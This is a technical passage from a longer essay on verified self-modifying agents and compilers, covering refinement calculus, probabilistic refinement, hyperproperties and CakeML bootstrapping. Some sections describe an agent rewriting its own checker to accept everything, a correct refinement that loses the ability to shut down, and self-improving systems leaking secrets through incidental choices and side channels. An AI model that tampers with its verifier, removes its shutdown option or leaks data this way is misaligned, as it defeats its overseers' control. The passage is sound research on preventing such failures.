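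Some smaller projects needed even less supervision. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), de Moura describes Radix, a small language that ten agents built in a weekend, with five verified optimisations and 52 complete theorems. He wrote none of the code. Rinard points out that Radix is a less demanding test than Axon because it runs programs in an interpreter and generates no machine code.

### Where the checker must live

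All these designs assume that the rewriter cannot alter its checker. In Axon this holds because an optimisation receives a program and returns a program, and has no access to the compiler's own code. An agent that can edit all its own files can make the checker accept everything, which is usually easier than finding a better program.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) closes off this shortcut for agents that prove mathematical theorems. The agents may rewrite their prompts, tools and working methods, including the code that produces later versions. Lean and the scoring code sit in a fixed runtime outside the editable workspace. The runtime ignores an agent's report of success and checks the proof again against the original problem statement. It rejects incomplete proofs and commands that would let an agent substitute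 a different theorem. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime blocks or reverses changes to its own files.

Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out competition-style problems that the best tested agent solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. This was a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The fixed verifier checks the agents' proofs of theorems, but a rewritten agent only has to pass basic tests showing that it runs and returns output in the right form. One agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the problems, fewer than the original agent. Keeping the verifier separate prevents agents from changing what counts as "solved", but it does not ensure that an agent's successor is as good as the agent or pursues the same goal.

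Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that some such separation is unavoidable. In their model, a program's code includes an evaluator and a modifier. At each step the program simulates itself for a limited time, the evaluator judges the simulation, and the modifier computes the next version. They state a theorem that any program of this kind can become any possible program in finitely many steps. If so, the program can overwrite any safety rule stored in its code, as well as the evaluator that enforces the rule. They conclude that only a boundary outside the program can preserve a rule unconditionally.

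The proof has a gap. It uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through all possible texts in order. But by the paper's definition, a step uses the evaluator and modifier that the program already contains, and these determine exactly one next version, so each program has only one possible sequence of successors. If its modifier always returns the code unchanged, the program never changes and keeps every rule it contains. Under this definition, the evaluator affects both which paths a system takes and which programs it can reach, although Zhang and colleagues remark that it does not affect which programs are reachable in principle.

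If a program can write to all of its code, no rule is safe merely because of where it is stored. Whether a rule lasts depends on how the whole program behaves. Suppose the evaluator accepts only successors that contain the same rule and the same evaluator, and that submit every further change to that evaluator. If the first version has these features, then by induction every later version does too, and the rule lasts forever without any outside boundary.

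This induction holds only if the evaluator is right about what it accepts, the hardware runs the code as the semantics describes, and only approved steps change the code. A write past the end of an array could break the last condition. The paper is therefore right that an internal rule is not *unconditionally* safe, but neither is an external one. The runtime that Li and colleagues built depends on the operating system to keep processes apart. Zhang and colleagues want human and institutional oversight as the boundary, and people can be careless or deceived. The case for an external checker is mainly practical, since it is usually easier to show that an agent cannot write to certain files than that every successor it might accept will leave a rule intact.

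A permanently fixed checker cannot be extended to recognise new kinds of correct work, a problem that Axon's developers met. Milawa, a theorem prover, avoids this problem by allowing its checker to be replaced. According to *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, the initial proof checker accepts only the most basic steps of the logic, but a special command replaces the current checker with one that the user supplies. The project's page, *Milawa*, describes a chain of increasingly powerful checkers A, B, C and so on. A verifies that B accepts only formulas that A would accept, and B then verifies C. The last checker can follow much larger steps of reasoning than the first, but it accepts no formula that the first would not.

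Milawa's soundness still depends on about 2,000 lines of its code, which contain the initial checker and set up the loop that handles commands, including requests to replace the checker. *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015) extends the evidence for the prover's soundness down to the machine code that runs it. A self-modifying agent could likewise improve its checker along with the rest of its code, as long as it could not bypass the procedure by which the old checker approves each new one. Milawa's task is easier in one respect, because all its checkers work within the same logic and none has to approve a successor that can prove more than it can.

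## How can a program change its behaviour and still meet its specification?

Milawa's later checkers accept no new formulas, and the file-opening agent's faster lookups don't let it open any new files. But an agent that becomes more capable has to act differently in some situations, and semantic preservation often rules that out.

Leroy uses prime numbers to illustrate a looser requirement, that the compiled program only has to meet the specification. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. The compiled program behaves differently from the source but still meets the specification. A compiler that only has to preserve the specification can therefore make changes to this program that would be wrong for most others.

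The drawback is that the proof now depends on the specification, so developers may have to redo it when the specification changes. If users later need a prime below 10, the program that prints 7 still qualifies, but the one that prints 11 doesn't. Semantic preservation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any particular specification.

### Specifications as programs

The *refinement calculus* is a set of rules for turning a specification into a program in small steps. Ralph-Johan Back developed the first version in the late 1970s, building on Edsger Dijkstra's work on program correctness. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) presents a version developed at Oxford.

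The calculus describes a program by what it guarantees about the state in which it stops. The *weakest precondition* wp(P, R) is true in exactly those starting states from which the program P is certain to stop with the condition R true. For example, if P subtracts 1 from the whole number x, and R is x ≥ 0, then wp(P, R) is x ≥ 1. Three rules cover much of a simple language:

- wp(x := E, R) is R with E in place of x.
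- wp(P; Q, R) = wp(P, wp(Q, R)), where P; Q runs P and then Q.
- wp(P ⊓ Q, R) = wp(P, R) and wp(Q, R), where P ⊓ Q may run either program.

Computer scientists call ⊓ *demonic choice* because a guarantee has to hold even if an adversary makes the choice. A program that uses ⊓ to set x to either 1 or 2 guarantees x > 0, but not x = 1.

A *specification statement*, written w: [pre, post], stands for a piece of program that nobody has written yet. If it starts in a state where pre is true, it must stop in a state where post is true, and it may change only the variables w. Leaving aside conditions that mention the variables' initial values, its weakest precondition is

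wp(w: [pre, post], R) = pre, and for every value of w, post implies R

No computer can run such a statement directly, but it has a weakest precondition just as ordinary code does. Developers can therefore mix specifications and code in one program and compare any two versions. Q refines P, written P ⊑ Q, if

for every R: wp(P, R) ⟹ wp(Q, R)

So Q guarantees everything that P guarantees. This is the earlier idea of refinement, applied to final states instead of traces.

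Besides settling choices that the old program left open, the new one can handle cases for which the old one guaranteed nothing. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock give an example in *Refinement*. Their original operation adds an element to a set and reports "Okay", provided that the element is not already there. The refined operation also accepts an element that is already there, leaving the set unchanged and reporting "AlreadyMember". This still meets the original specification, which guaranteed nothing for that case. The same freedom allowed a successor of the C agent to do harm after its permissions array overflowed.

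### Deriving a lookup in four steps

The file-opening agent needs a routine that finds a name v on its list a, whose positions run from 0 to N − 1. For simplicity, suppose that v is on the list. The specification, adapted from an example by Morgan and colleagues, is

```
i: [a is alphabetical and v is in a,  0 ≤ i < N and a[i] = v]
```

It leaves the search method open. If v is on the list more than once, it also leaves open which position the routine returns.

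The first step uses the law of *weakening the precondition*, which allows a program to work in more situations than the specification requires. Here the developer drops the requirement that the list be alphabetical.

```
i: [v is in a,  0 ≤ i < N and a[i] = v]
```

The law of *sequential composition* then splits the task in two at a condition the developer chooses. Let Inv be the condition "i ≥ 0, and v is at position i or later".

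```
i: [v is in a,  Inv];
i: [Inv,  0 ≤ i < N and a[i] = v]
```

The law of *iteration* allows a loop to replace the second part. Each pass must keep Inv true and reduce N − i, which cannot fall below zero, so that the loop eventually ends. The symbol i₀ stands for the value of i at the start of the pass.

```
i: [v is in a,  Inv];
while a[i] ≠ v do
    i: [Inv and a[i] ≠ v,  Inv and 0 ≤ N − i < N − i₀]
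```

The last step applies the law of *assignment* twice. A developer may replace w: [pre, post] with w := E if pre implies post with E in place of w. Setting i to 0 makes Inv true, because v is somewhere on the list. Inside the loop, v is at position i or later but not at i, so it is at i + 1 or later. Adding 1 to i therefore keeps Inv true.

```
i := 0;
while a[i] ≠ v do
    i := i + 1
```

This is the agent's original top-to-bottom search. It meets the specification because refinement is transitive, as it was for CompCert's passes. The developer could also work on one part at a time because refinement is *monotonic*, meaning that if P ⊑ Q, replacing P with Q inside a larger program refines that program.

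Monotonicity would let an agent improve one routine without proving the rest of its code correct again, but it doesn't always hold. Cavalcanti and colleagues mention object-oriented programs in which one part refers to private details of another. An agent that reads its own source code could be another exception, because two routines with the same effects can have different text.

In *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories*, Absar (2026) finds the same structure in compilers for AI models. One step splits a matrix multiplication into smaller loops, and another decides how to store the numbers in memory. Engineers can make these decisions separately, and together the steps amount to a single claim that the machine code performs the original multiplication. However, in MLIR, a widely used framework for building such compilers, each step is justified by ordinary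 code and tests, not formal proofs.

A developer can also write a specification that no runnable program can meet. The statement w: [true, false] requires the program to stop in a state where a false condition is true. It refines every program, but no runnable program refines it. Morgan and colleagues call it a *miracle* and point out that such a mistake leads to a dead end but never to a wrong program. This suits a rewriter that works by trial and error. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) proposes a system in which a language model chooses a refinement law and writes the corresponding code, which automatic provers then check. After several failures, the system returns to the previous step and the model chooses another law.

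### How choices disappear over many steps

The top-to-bottom search does more than its specification requires. It works on lists in any order and returns the first position of a repeated name. The faster lookup guarantees neither. On the list "memo, memo, plan", it checks the middle and returns position 1, while the original search returns position 0. Both answers are correct, so the faster lookup refines the specification but not the original search.

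A checker that compared only the two routines would reject the faster one, but a checker that compared the whole agent's traces would accept it, because the agent keeps its list in order and opens the same file whichever position it finds. Whether a new version must preserve an incidental choice depends on what the checker counts as behaviour.

*Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires the program to store their sum in x and allows any final value of y. A developer writes a loop that repeatedly adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y until y reaches 0. The single instruction x := x + y also meets the specification, but it doesn't refine the loop, because a refinement must also set y to 0 and this instruction leaves y unchanged. The loop's code doesn't show that only the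 sum was required.

These effects accumulate. For any input that the original specification covers, let Bₙ be the set of outcomes that version n allows. If each version refines the one before, then

B₀ ⊇ B₁ ⊇ B₂ ⊇ …

A self-modification can shrink the set of allowed behaviours but never enlarge it. Suppose the specification allows the program to print any prime, the first version narrows this to 7 or 11, and the second always prints 7. Every later version must then print 7, even if users would prefer 11. A long series of self-modifications could make many arbitrary decisions permanent in this way, even though every proof was valid.

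Human developers avoid some of these traps by returning to an earlier specification. In *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, McIver and Morgan (2020) derive a program that uses a fair coin to imitate a coin that lands heads with any chosen probability p. Their plan is to pick two probabilities whose average is p, flip the fair coin to select one of them as the new p, and repeat until p is 0 or 1. Setting both probabilities to p would satisfy the averaging requirement, but p would never change and the loop would never end. They instead set at least one of the two to 0 or 1, so each flip has at least an even chance of ending the loop. An agent that had already committed to setting both to p, and kept no earlier specification, could not make this correction by refinement.

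The alternative is to check every version against the original specification. The order of the versions then doesn't matter, and a choice made by one version doesn't restrict the next. The faster lookup and the instruction that leaves y unchanged both pass. But this check protects only what the specification covers, so under the revocation rule it would still accept the useless agent that denies every request.

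Diallo and colleagues propose a test that uses both the specification and the previous version. For deterministic programs, a new version is *more correct* than the old one for a given specification if it gives acceptable results on every input where the old one did, and possibly on others. For example, if the old version is right on inputs 1 to 4, a new version that is right on inputs 1 to 5 is more correct, even if it gives different acceptable answers on inputs 1 to 4. Despite its name, the relation also holds between equally correct versions.

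Under this test, later versions can repair earlier mistakes, which a chain of refinements would preserve. According to *Programming Without Refining* (2018), a more correct program is also at least as reliable, no matter how likely each input is. A fully correct program is more correct than any candidate, so no sequence of steps can rule it out. Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that they lack adequate empirical evidence for the method's advantages, and that using the specification throughout may add complexity.

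They also show that one program refines another exactly when it is more correct with respect to *every* specification. A checker without a stated goal must therefore preserve even the incidental behaviour of the current code.

The original specification may forbid a desirable change even when the goal is stated. Absar's example is adding three numbers in low-precision arithmetic, where a different order can change the rounded result. The compiler may reorder the sum only if its contract allows it. For a self-modifying agent, someone other than the rewriter would have to loosen the contract.

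### When outcomes have probabilities and payoffs

So far a program has either guaranteed a condition or not. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a closer comparison uses numbers. In the language pGCL, which McIver and Morgan use, a payoff function f assigns a number to each final state, and wp(P, f) is the expected payoff that P guarantees. P ₚ⊕ Q stands for a program that runs P with probability p and Q otherwise. Two rules show the difference between chance and an open choice:

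- wp(P ₚ⊕ Q, f) = p · wp(P, f) + (1 − p) · wp(Q, f)
- wp(P ⊓ Q, f) = the smaller of wp(P, f) and wp(Q, f)

A random choice is valued at the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, and a choice left open is valued at its lowest possible payoff. An ordinary condition is a special case in which the payoff is 1 when the condition is true and 0 when it is false.

*Probabilistic refinement* requires that no guaranteed payoff falls. As Ndukwu and McIver (2011), in *Model exploration and analysis for quantitative safety refinement in probabilistic B*, define it, P ⊑ Q if

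for every f: wp(P, f) ≤ wp(Q, f)

in every starting state. A step that improves one payoff at the expense of another is therefore not a refinement.

McIver and Morgan describe a "capricious coin" that lands on each side with probability at least 1/3 but is otherwise unpredictable. Suppose payoff f is 9 for heads and 3 for tails, while payoff g is 3 for heads and 9 for tails. If heads has probability p, the expected value of f is 3 + 6p. This is lowest when p = 1/3, so the coin guarantees an expected value of at least 5 for f. By symmetry, it guarantees the same for g.

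| Program | Probability of heads | Guaranteed f | Guaranteed g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capricious coin | 1/3 to 2/3 | 5 | 5 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Biased coin | 2/3 | 7 | 5 |
| Always heads | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The fair coin and the biased coin both refine the capricious coin. "Always heads" doesn't, because it lowers the guaranteed value of g from 5 to 3. An agent whose utility function is f would do best by always choosing heads, but refinement forbids this.

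Here too, a version can limit its successors' choices. Once a version uses the fair coin, a successor can't switch to the biased coin, because g would fall from 6 to 5. The successor can't change the probabilities at all, because the two payoffs always add up to 12, so raising the expected value of one lowers that of the other. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012) notes that probabilistic choice, unlike demonic choice, "cannot be refined away".

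Probabilistic refinement never lowers the guaranteed value of any payoff. This is more than is needed to preserve one utility function, but it protects the agent's utility without anyone having to write it down. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so the actual average can still fall. Suppose the semantics describes a device as a capricious coin, but the device actually lands heads two-thirds of the time. Replacing it with a fair coin is a valid refinement that raises the guaranteed value of f from 5 to 6, but it lowers the actual average from 7 to 6.

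If the utility function u is known, a checker can instead require only that wp(P, u) never falls. This would allow the switch to "always heads" when u is f. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) describes a transformation of this kind, which resolves a program's open choices for one payoff function and raises or maintains the minimum expected outcome. Alternatively, the checker can require every version to guarantee some fixed minimum, as in the specifications that Ndukwu and McIver study. A successor could then perform worse than its predecessor as long as it still met the minimum.

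Any of these tests can miss part of what the designers value. In pGCL, payoffs can't be negative and a run that never ends earns 0. A designer who adds a constant to remove negative utilities therefore raises the payoff of every finished run relative to one that never ends. The payoff also depends only on the final state, so if an agent should avoid causing damage while it runs, its program needs a variable that records the damage, and the payoff function must use it.

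## Which properties can be lost even when every step is a correct refinement?

Refinement can remove some of a program's possible runs but never adds any. A rule that each run must satisfy on its own, such as the file-opening agent's revocation rule, therefore still holds. But removing runs can break requirements that depend on what else the program could have done.

### Requirements on one run and on all runs

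A *trace property*, the simplest kind of specification, is a requirement that can be judged on each run separately. It is a set P of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if all of the program's traces T are in P (T ⊆ P). *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) starts from an older theorem that every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. The bad thing must occur after finitely many events, and nothing later can undo it. The revocation rule is a safety property because the trace "grant, revoke, request, open" breaks it however the run continues. A *liveness property* requires that something good happens, and that good thing must remain possible whatever has happened so far. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because a pending request can always be answered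 later.

A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of a program's runs. Formally, it is a set H of sets of traces, and a program whose set of traces is T satisfies it if T ∈ H. Secrecy is the standard example. Whether a program that prints 1 leaks a secret depends on what it could have printed if the secret had been different, so one can't tell from a single run.

Clarkson and Schneider extend the distinction between safety and liveness to hyperproperties. Any violation of a *hypersafety* property shows up in a finite set of partial runs, such as two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs. Any finite set of partial runs can be made to satisfy a *hyperliveness* property by continuing those runs or adding others.

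### What refinement preserves

Let T be the original program's set of traces and T′ the successor's. Setting aside programs that go wrong, refinement means that T′ ⊆ T, so it preserves every trace property. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019) note in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* that the converse also holds, so a successor that preserves every trace property is a refinement. This is because T is itself a trace property, and satisfying it means that T′ ⊆ T.

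Refinement also preserves every *subset-closed* hyperproperty, meaning one that holds for every subset of T whenever it holds for T. All hypersafety properties are subset-closed, because any bad set of runs in T′ would already be in T.

If a property H is not subset-closed, some set T satisfies it while a subset T′ of T does not, so going from T to T′ is a correct refinement that loses H. Other refinements may preserve H, but each one needs its own proof.

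To preserve every hyperproperty, a compiler must leave a program's set of traces unchanged. It could not even replace a scheduler that runs tasks in an unspecified order with one that uses a fixed order, as Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) point out in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*. They also prove that preserving hyperliveness alone is just as demanding. Suppose a compiler changes a program's set of traces from T to a different set T′. The original program meets the requirement "the set of traces is not exactly T′", but the compiled program does not. This requirement is hyperliveness because adding one more trace to T′ is enough to satisfy it.

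### The refinement paradox

Suppose a program holds a secret bit and outputs another bit. Its specification allows either output whatever the secret is, so there are four possible runs. One refinement keeps two of them.

| Secret | Output | In the specification | In the refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

A correct refinement can lose confidentiality. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives the example of refining "choose v from T" into "set v to h", where v is visible, h is hidden and T is their shared range of values. The classical rules accept this step because it only narrows an open choice. However, anyone who knows the refined program can then learn h exactly from v, while someone who knows only the specification learns nothing about h from it.

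Most refinements of this specification leak information about the secret. For each of the secret's two values, a refinement can allow the output 0, the output 1 or both, which gives nine programs, counting the specification itself. Only the three that allow the same outputs for both values hide the secret completely.

Computer scientists call this the *refinement paradox*, though the specification may never have been secure. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* (McIver, 2003) quotes Roscoe's remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave insecurely. Whether the specification was secure depends on how one defines secrecy.

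*Generalized noninterference* requires that, for any two runs of a program, the program also has a run with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. The specification satisfies this because it contains every combination of secret and output. The refinement violates it because it keeps the run with secret 0 and output 0 and the run with secret 1 and output 1, but removes the run with secret 0 and output 1.

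*Observational determinism* requires that any two runs with the same public inputs look the same to an outside observer. The specification fails because its output can vary. A program that always outputs 0 passes, and so do all its refinements, because removing runs cannot create two runs that look different. Observational determinism therefore survives refinement, but it also forbids harmless variation, such as an unpredictable order of tasks unrelated to any secret.

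Both definitions are forms of noninterference. The 2019 paper by Abate and colleagues uses a subset-closed definition, so it correctly states that ordinary compiler correctness preserves noninterference, even though a correct compiler may not preserve the generalized version.

Another weakness of generalized noninterference is that it ignores how often each run occurs. A program that outputs the secret bit 99 times in 100 and the opposite bit otherwise passes, because both outputs are possible for either secret. To exclude such programs, Clarkson and Schneider describe a probabilistic version in which the probability of each public trace must be the same whatever the secret is.

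### Stopping, fairness and average performance

Applying Clarkson and Schneider's test to an agent's goals shows that several natural requirements can be lost even when every step is a correct refinement. This use of the test is an extrapolation, since they write about computer security.

Suppose an agent may shut down or carry on after each task, and its owners want shutdown to remain possible. A successor that always carries on is a correct refinement, but it can never shut down. The owners' requirement is not a trace property, because a single run in which the agent carries on doesn't show whether it could have stopped. Clarkson and Schneider classify a similar requirement, that every starting state has at least one run that terminates, as hyperliveness.

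The owners could instead require that the agent take no further action once the operator presses a stop button. This is a safety property, so every refinement keeps it. But the semantics must record a press whether or not the agent reads the button. Otherwise a successor that never checks the button would have no traces containing a press and so satisfy the requirement trivially.

Even-handedness can also be lost. Suppose an agent gives one appointment a day to either of two people. If its specification leaves the choice open, a refinement could favour the same person every day. "Either person might get it" and "each has an equal chance" are both requirements on the whole set of runs. The probabilistic refinement that McIver and Morgan use would preserve an explicit fair coin flip. Without probabilities, the owners could require that the two people's totals never differ by more than one.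 That is a safety property, but it lets everyone predict who is next whenever the totals differ.

Clarkson and Schneider's example of an average performance property is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. Suppose a program has three runs with one response each, taking 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 seconds. The mean is 0.9 seconds. If a refinement removes the fastest run, the mean rises to 1.15 seconds and breaks the limit, even though the successor does nothing the original could not do.

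If the traces record time, correct refinement would preserve a limit on every response, which is a safety property, and a limit on the mean within each run, which is also a trace property. But the original program's slowest run would break both limits if they were set at one second. The owners would have to allow 1.7 seconds, which is a much weaker guarantee than the limit on the average that they wanted.

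### What correct compilers leak

In the refinement paradox, the leak is in the program's output. Compilers can also leak secrets through effects that their semantics does not record at all. D’Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, collect cases in which standard optimisations, proved correct by others, defeat a program's defences. One is the deleted password overwrite that Bowman also discusses. Others are less obvious:

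- **Inlining** copies a function's code into the place that calls it. The function's private variables then share a region of memory with the caller's, so a secret can stay there until the caller finishes.
- **Code motion** changes the order of instructions. If a program loads a secret only after checking its privileges, the compiler may load the secret first and clear it if the check fails, because this is faster in the usual case.
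- **Common subexpression elimination** avoids repeating a calculation. A cryptographic function might do three multiplications and three additions on both sides of a branch, so that both take equally long. If one side repeats the same calculation, the compiler does it once and triples the result. An attacker with a timer may then learn which side ran.

D'Silva and colleagues attribute the gap to proofs that model the state of the program but not of the machine. In the usual model of C, a function's variables stop existing when it returns, but in real memory their values remain until something overwrites them.

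The file-opening agent's cache has a similar flaw. It is harmless with a single user, but if several people shared the agent, a user who got an unusually quick answer could infer that someone had recently asked for the same file. The caching agent's traces are still identical to the original's because traces don't include time.

Abate and colleagues' 2019 paper formalizes how compilation can introduce timing leaks. Suppose the compiled program's traces record time and the source program's do not. Two source runs that look the same to an observer might take 42 and 43 units of time after compilation. The compiler is still correct, but it preserves secrecy only against observers who cannot measure time.

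Turning off all optimisations would remove these leaks, but it would also make programs slower. D'Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown as an example. C also has a keyword, "volatile", that is meant to stop the compiler from optimising certain memory accesses, but programmers often misuse it and some compilers handle it incorrectly.

Another option is to let the compiler optimise freely and check each result for new leaks, but this is much harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) studied the optimisation that deletes unused assignments, such as the password overwrite. A checker can decide in polynomial time whether a deletion is correct, but whether it adds a leak is undecidable in general, and very hard (PSPACE-hard) even for programs with finitely many states. They therefore designed a more cautious version of the optimisation and proved in advance that it adds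 no leaks. A self-modifying agent that relies on checking each successor could face the same difficulty, since a checker that can verify correctness may be unable to decide secrecy.

### Proofs that protect secrets

Morgan solves the paradox by changing the definition of refinement. He adds to each program state a *shadow*, the set of values the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. A refinement may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. If the secret h is 0 or 1, the shadow after "choose v from {0, 1}" is still {0, 1}. After "set v to h", it contains only the true value of h, so the new definition doesn't allow the second program to replace the first.

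In Morgan's system, a program cannot undo a leak by overwriting the visible value. For example, a program might copy a hidden value h into a visible variable v and then set v to 0. If a final instruction is added that sets v to any value, ordinary refinement allows the last two instructions to be replaced by one that leaves v unchanged, so the program can end with v equal to h. If refinement is not supposed to reveal anything new, the original program must already count as leaking. Morgan therefore assumes an observer who remembers every earlier value of v and sees which branches the program takes. Without this assumption, developers could not safely refine one part of a program without inspecting the rest.

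*On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) extends the idea to refinements that change how a program represents its data. New variables can create side channels, so the original model limits what an observer may learn from any later version.

For timing leaks, cryptographers write *constant-time* programs. Despite the name, such programs need not always take the same time. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, define the discipline with a *leakage trace*. It lists the memory addresses that a program reads or writes and the direction of each branch, but not the values in memory. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same leakage trace. For a program that reads a public username u and a secret passphrase s, the requirement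 is

there is a function f such that, for every u and s, the leakage trace is f(u)

The order of the phrases matters because if f could depend on s, it could return s, and the program could leak the whole passphrase. Even with the phrases in the correct order, an ordinary login program fails the condition, because it branches on whether the passphrase is right. Conoly and colleagues allow for this by letting f depend on u and on whether the passphrase matched, but on nothing else about the passphrase.

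Choices left to the compiler complicate the definition. A compiler may place a temporary array anywhere in memory, so the leakage trace can differ between two runs with identical inputs. Conoly and colleagues assume that some fixed but unspecified function chooses the address, using only the leakage trace so far. The compiler can then put the array where it likes, but its choice cannot reveal anything that the program has not already leaked. Their first version accidentally forced two allocations in a row to have the same address, because it did not record the chosen addresses in the leakage trace.

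With these definitions, they proved in Coq that the compiler for Bedrock2, a language similar to C, preserves constant-time behaviour down to machine code for RISC-V processors. The compiled program's leakage trace may differ from the source program's, as long as it can be computed from the source program's leakage and the compiler's permitted choices, without using the secret. This leaves the compiler free to optimise, and the proof required no changes to the existing Bedrock2 compiler.

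The proof covers only programs that terminate and relies on a model of what each machine instruction leaks. An earlier study extended 17 of CompCert's 20 passes to preserve constant-time behaviour, but assumed the languages were deterministic.

Even a simple reordering can lose a property. Suppose a program picks an arbitrary number, reads from memory and then prints the number. If the compiler moves the read to the start, the choice of number can depend on the address of the read, which was impossible in the original order. Conoly and colleagues also prove a looser guarantee that permits this reordering, but it protects only the leakage trace, not the printed number.

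### Choosing from a menu

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala warns that self-improving systems could exploit both kinds of gap. His example of an open choice is the order in which an email server lists messages. If the specification allows any order, the server could satisfy it and still arrange an employee's messages in a way that reveals the contents of the boss's inbox. A compiler that serves many customers could similarly use its incidental choices to reveal one customer's code to another.

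He also warns about side channels. Even if the server always gives the same answer, the time it takes may depend on the boss's inbox. If the total time is also the same, when the server writes to memory may still vary with the inbox, and a spy's program on the same machine might detect this.

As a remedy, Chlipala proposes a set of acceptable deterministic functions. The system may choose any one of them, so it "gets to surprise us exactly once". For the email server, the set could include sorting by date and sorting by sender, and every option would depend only on the employee's own messages.

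If the chosen function gives exactly one trace for each sequence of inputs, and every successor still accepts every sequence, then a refinement has no runs to remove. It must have the same traces, so every hyperproperty of the recorded events survives. But a successor can then improve only what the traces leave out, such as speed, and side channels arise from these unrecorded details. If the traces also recorded exact timing, the successor could not become faster. Conoly and colleagues avoid this dilemma for compilers by letting leakage change, as long as the change does not depend on secrets.

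The choice of function from the menu can leak information about the secret. Suppose the menu for the output bit contains "always 0" and "always 1". Neither function uses the secret, but a system that reads the secret before choosing can pick the function that matches it. A choice among n functions can reveal up to log₂ n bits. The constant-time definition rules this out by fixing f before the secret is known.

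A self-modifying agent may hold secrets throughout its existence, and each rewrite could give it another choice. If it chooses among n functions each time, k rewrites could reveal up to k · log₂ n bits, so a hundred choices between two harmless functions could reveal a hundred-bit key. To allow only one surprise, the designers would have to make the agent's first choice bind all its successors, which could also make a poor choice permanent. They could instead let successors choose again using only public information, which stops the leak but allows further surprises.

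Someone also has to write the menu, which is feasible for secrecy because one can describe the acceptable functions by what they are allowed to depend on. Chlipala imagines another menu, of functions that all respect human rights but design future factories in very different ways. He supposes that we "somehow know" every function on it is acceptable, but he offers no test for acceptability.

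## Does the guarantee survive when a compiler compiles itself again and again?

An agent that repeatedly chooses from a menu of rewrites can drift a little further from its goals each time. Correctness is better preserved over repeated rewrites. Compilers are a useful example because developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use each version to build the next.

### The induction

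Here, a compiler is *correct* if, whenever it compiles a source program p to a program q, q refines p. Correctness is a trace property because we can judge each run by its input and output alone, so refinement preserves it.

Let m₀ be a correct compiler in machine code, and let s₁ be the source code of a compiler, written in the language that m₀ compiles. Suppose someone has proved that s₁ is correct and never goes wrong. Running m₀ on s₁ produces an executable m₁. Since m₀ is correct, m₁ refines s₁, so anything m₁ outputs is something s₁ could have output for the same input. Since s₁ is correct, those outputs all refine their inputs, so m₁ is correct too. Then m₁ can compile a source s₂ to produce m₂, and by induction every later version is correct, as long as someone has proved the same of each source. The sources may all be the same text, or each may add new optimisations.

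The argument works only if "refines" means the same thing in every round, so the semantics of the source language and of the machine must stay fixed. If the developers change the source language so that −7 / 2 equals −4 instead of −3, the old proof no longer applies to a compiler whose own source contains such a division. That compiler may behave differently once a version with the new rule compiles it, even though nobody edited its source.

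The proof must also be about the exact source given to the compiler, and the trusted base must stay the same. The list of assumptions doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but each round gives a false assumption another chance to do damage. For example, Monniaux and Boulmé found registers missing from CompCert's machine descriptions, which would stay harmless only until someone added an optimisation that exposed the omission.

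If the source s never changes and always gives the same output for the same input, every correct executable of s produces the same file when it compiles s. So if another compiler built m₀ from s, m₁ may differ from m₀, but m₂ and every later executable are identical to m₁.

### How CakeML compiled itself inside a theorem prover

The induction needs a first executable that is known to be correct. Developers usually build that executable with an older, unverified compiler, which may have bugs. The developers of CakeML, a language based on Standard ML, avoided this by running their compiler inside the theorem prover HOL4. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues wrote in *CakeML* (2014) that, to their knowledge, this was the first *bootstrapping* of a formally verified compiler, meaning that the compiler compiled itself.

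Kumar breaks the method into steps in his thesis. The developers first define the compiler as a mathematical function, here called compile, using equations in the prover's logic.

1. The developers prove that compile is correct for all inputs.
2. A tool translates the equations into CakeML source code and proves that this source computes the function compile. In the thesis's simplest example, the source has 247 declarations.
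3. The prover evaluates compile on that source. It repeatedly replaces one side of an equation with the other until only a concrete list of instructions remains. Every replacement is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem: compile(source) = code.
4. The prover combines the three theorems. The code behaves as the source does, and the source computes compile, so the code computes compile.

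In the third step, the prover does the compiler's work by proof, without using a compiler executable. This is slow. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the compiler with 12 intermediate languages. Translating that version took about nine hours, and evaluating it took 24 to 30 hours.

Deciding which values to keep in registers took too long by inference inside the prover, so a fast program outside it made the decisions. That program came from the translated source of CakeML's own verified register allocator. The prover checked every decision, so using the program added no assumptions to the final theorem.

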